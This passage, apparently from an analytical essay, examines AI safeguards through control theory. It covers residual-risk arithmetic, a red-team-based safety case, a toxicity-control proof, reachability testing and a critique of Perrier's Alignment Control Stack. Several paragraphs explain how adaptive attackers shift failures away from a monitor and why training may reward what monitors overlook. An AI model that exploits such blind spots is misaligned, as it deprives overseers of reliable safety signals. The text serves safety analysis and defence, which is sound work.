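Attackers violate the assumption about errors most directly. In the example, 140 of 200 failures pass through the channel. If attackers learn where the layer acts and half of those failures move elsewhere, m falls to 0.35 and the residual rate doubles to 1.34%. The monitor still catches 95% of what reaches it, but the number of alarms falls by half, so an operator who watches only the alarms would think safety had improved.

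Users can adapt without any bad intent. Suppose people catch half of a model's errors themselves, so a 2% error rate causes harm in 1% of cases. A layer that cuts the error rate to 0.67% should cut the harm to about 0.33%. But if people come to trust the model and stop checking, harm falls only to 0.67%, so the layer removes two thirds of the errors but only one third of the harm.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for attackers who adapt. It describes a hypothetical developer that pays a red team to evade its safeguards and records how many harmful requests each member gets answered as they spend more hours trying. Experts then estimate how many would-be attackers would spend a given amount of time. The result is a risk estimate that depends on attackers' effort, which the developer can compare with the risk if it had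 never released the model.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps testing after release because safeguards can become less effective as more people attack them. The developer also has to respond before the estimated risk crosses a set limit. Clymer and colleagues use one month as a placeholder for the response time, and require the developer to bound the risk for that month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. This sets m·r·a to zero in the residual formula. For a service with 10,000 cases a month, the developer would then have to tolerate 200 failures in that month instead of 67.

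The assumption that effects add is exact for the car on a hill but often fails for an AI agent, because a block can change the agent's next action. Ray's strict gate prevented many attacks, but a few others succeeded only when it was present, so counting only the prevented attacks would overestimate its benefit.

Researchers can make the effects add by choosing a suitable mathematical model. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, treat a language model's layers as continuous time. A controller adjusts the numbers that represent the first token so that a toxicity score for the last token stays a set distance below a threshold. Their robustness proof covers a disturbance d that is added to the control u, such as an error in applying the correction. It excludes disturbances that directly alter the toxicity score's rate of change. They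 offer only a sketch for errors in their equations for the language model, and claim no theorem.

The proof also assumes that corrections can be of any size and that the controller updates them continuously. Singh and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with just two tokens. None of the 150 runs without disturbances crossed the toxicity threshold, but two (1.3%) came closer to it than the guaranteed margin allows. They suspect this happened because the simulation runs in discrete time steps, which the continuous theory doesn't cover. Their filter still stayed farther from the threshold than an earlier one, with a median closest distance of 0.34 compared with 0.08. They say the guarantees apply to the mathematical model and its toxicity score, not to a language model in use.

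A channel can also change without anyone modifying the layer. A new tool or a software update may open a route that no check covers, and a new model may respond differently to the same correction. Bensalem and colleagues list keeping an agent safe in real time as the system's dynamics change as one of the open problems for their own design.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured how much control depends on the setting. They sampled many inputs to find which outputs a user could produce from a given starting point, then repeated this from other starting points and kept the outputs reachable from nearly all of them. Their method works on any model without knowledge of its internals. If there are ten possible outcomes, 104 sampled inputs are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every outcome that such inputs produce at least 5% of the time.

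In one test, a simulated user asked three small models for a story with a certain degree of formality and corrected them over five turns. Without examples in the first request, the user could not bring any of the models to every degree of formality. With five examples, the user could do so for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B but not for SmolLM3-3B. The models often overshot after a correction, even though the user had told them the requested score and the score of the story they had produced.

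These guarantees don't apply to new kinds of input, new measures or new starting points. An engineer could use the method to check whether a layer that rewrites prompts can reliably bring about a safe reply, but would have to repeat the check after changing the model. The method also ignores outcomes less likely than the chosen probability threshold, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

### Perrier's case for formal control theory

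Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment. According to Perrier, much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, so its results are hard to generalise or compare. Researchers also lack a common account of where each safeguard acts and how safeguards affect one another.

To address the lack of a common account, Perrier proposes the Alignment Control Stack, which divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten levels. From lowest to highest, they are hardware, system software, the software framework for building models, the model's architecture, training, the model's behaviour, interpretability, preferences and rewards, interactions among agents, and effects on society. For each level, Perrier lists what people can measure, what they can change and what those changes cannot fix.

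The stack helps answer the first question in the test. Perrier notes that poor training data can undermine even a sophisticated output filter, and that people who discover a wrong objective at a high level must eventually correct it lower down, for example in the data. A learned bad trait fits this description because it should be corrected in training. The ordering helps less with a wrong rule, which can be part of a check at any level.

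The case for formal methods is harder to assess. Perrier illustrates it with a small model of training:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the correction at each training step, and ξ is random noise from training. The safety score y, such as toxicity, is a single number that depends on the weights through a known list of numbers c and includes measurement noise v. The correction u has one entry for every weight, so B is minus the identity matrix and every disturbance to the weights is matched. The example therefore assumes that no channel is missing.

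The weights are also hard to observe, because y reveals only one combination of them. Perrier estimates them from y with a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring a hidden state from noisy measurements, and gives a solution with a constant gain. But the equation for that gain has a solution only if the training noise acts along a single direction, which is unrealistic for a model with billions of weights.

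In a model with two weights and c = (1, 0), the safety score depends only on the first weight. The controller can keep that weight near its target, but noise accumulates in the second weight without affecting the score. After 10,000 steps, the second weight's typical error is 100 times the size of one step's noise, while the safety score still looks good. More scores would reveal more combinations of weights, but the controller would still need target values for the weights, and nobody knows what weights a well-behaved model should have.

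Perrier argues that modern AI is not too complex for such methods, because control theory includes tools for uncertain and high-dimensional systems, so even an approximate model can provide safety bounds. That is true if the engineer can bound the model's error. But adaptive attackers, and training that rewards whatever the monitor overlooks, tend to push errors beyond any bound an engineer sets from past data. Control theorists have not fully solved the problem for ordinary machines either. *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (Cohen, Ong and Ames, 2026) describes guaranteeing safety under unmatched disturbances as still a key challenge in nonlinear control.

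Perrier's case is strongest where the state and the control are well defined, as they are for computing hardware, activations and sequences of tool calls. Singh and colleagues had to state which disturbances their proof excludes, even for a tiny transformer, and people who test safeguards informally rarely do this. No one has a state equation for training, user behaviour or society that is accurate enough to support a guarantee. A formal model can at least help researchers decide what to measure at those levels, as the two-weight example does by showing that they need a second score. Perrier accepts that experiments remain necessary and asks that formal models guide them.
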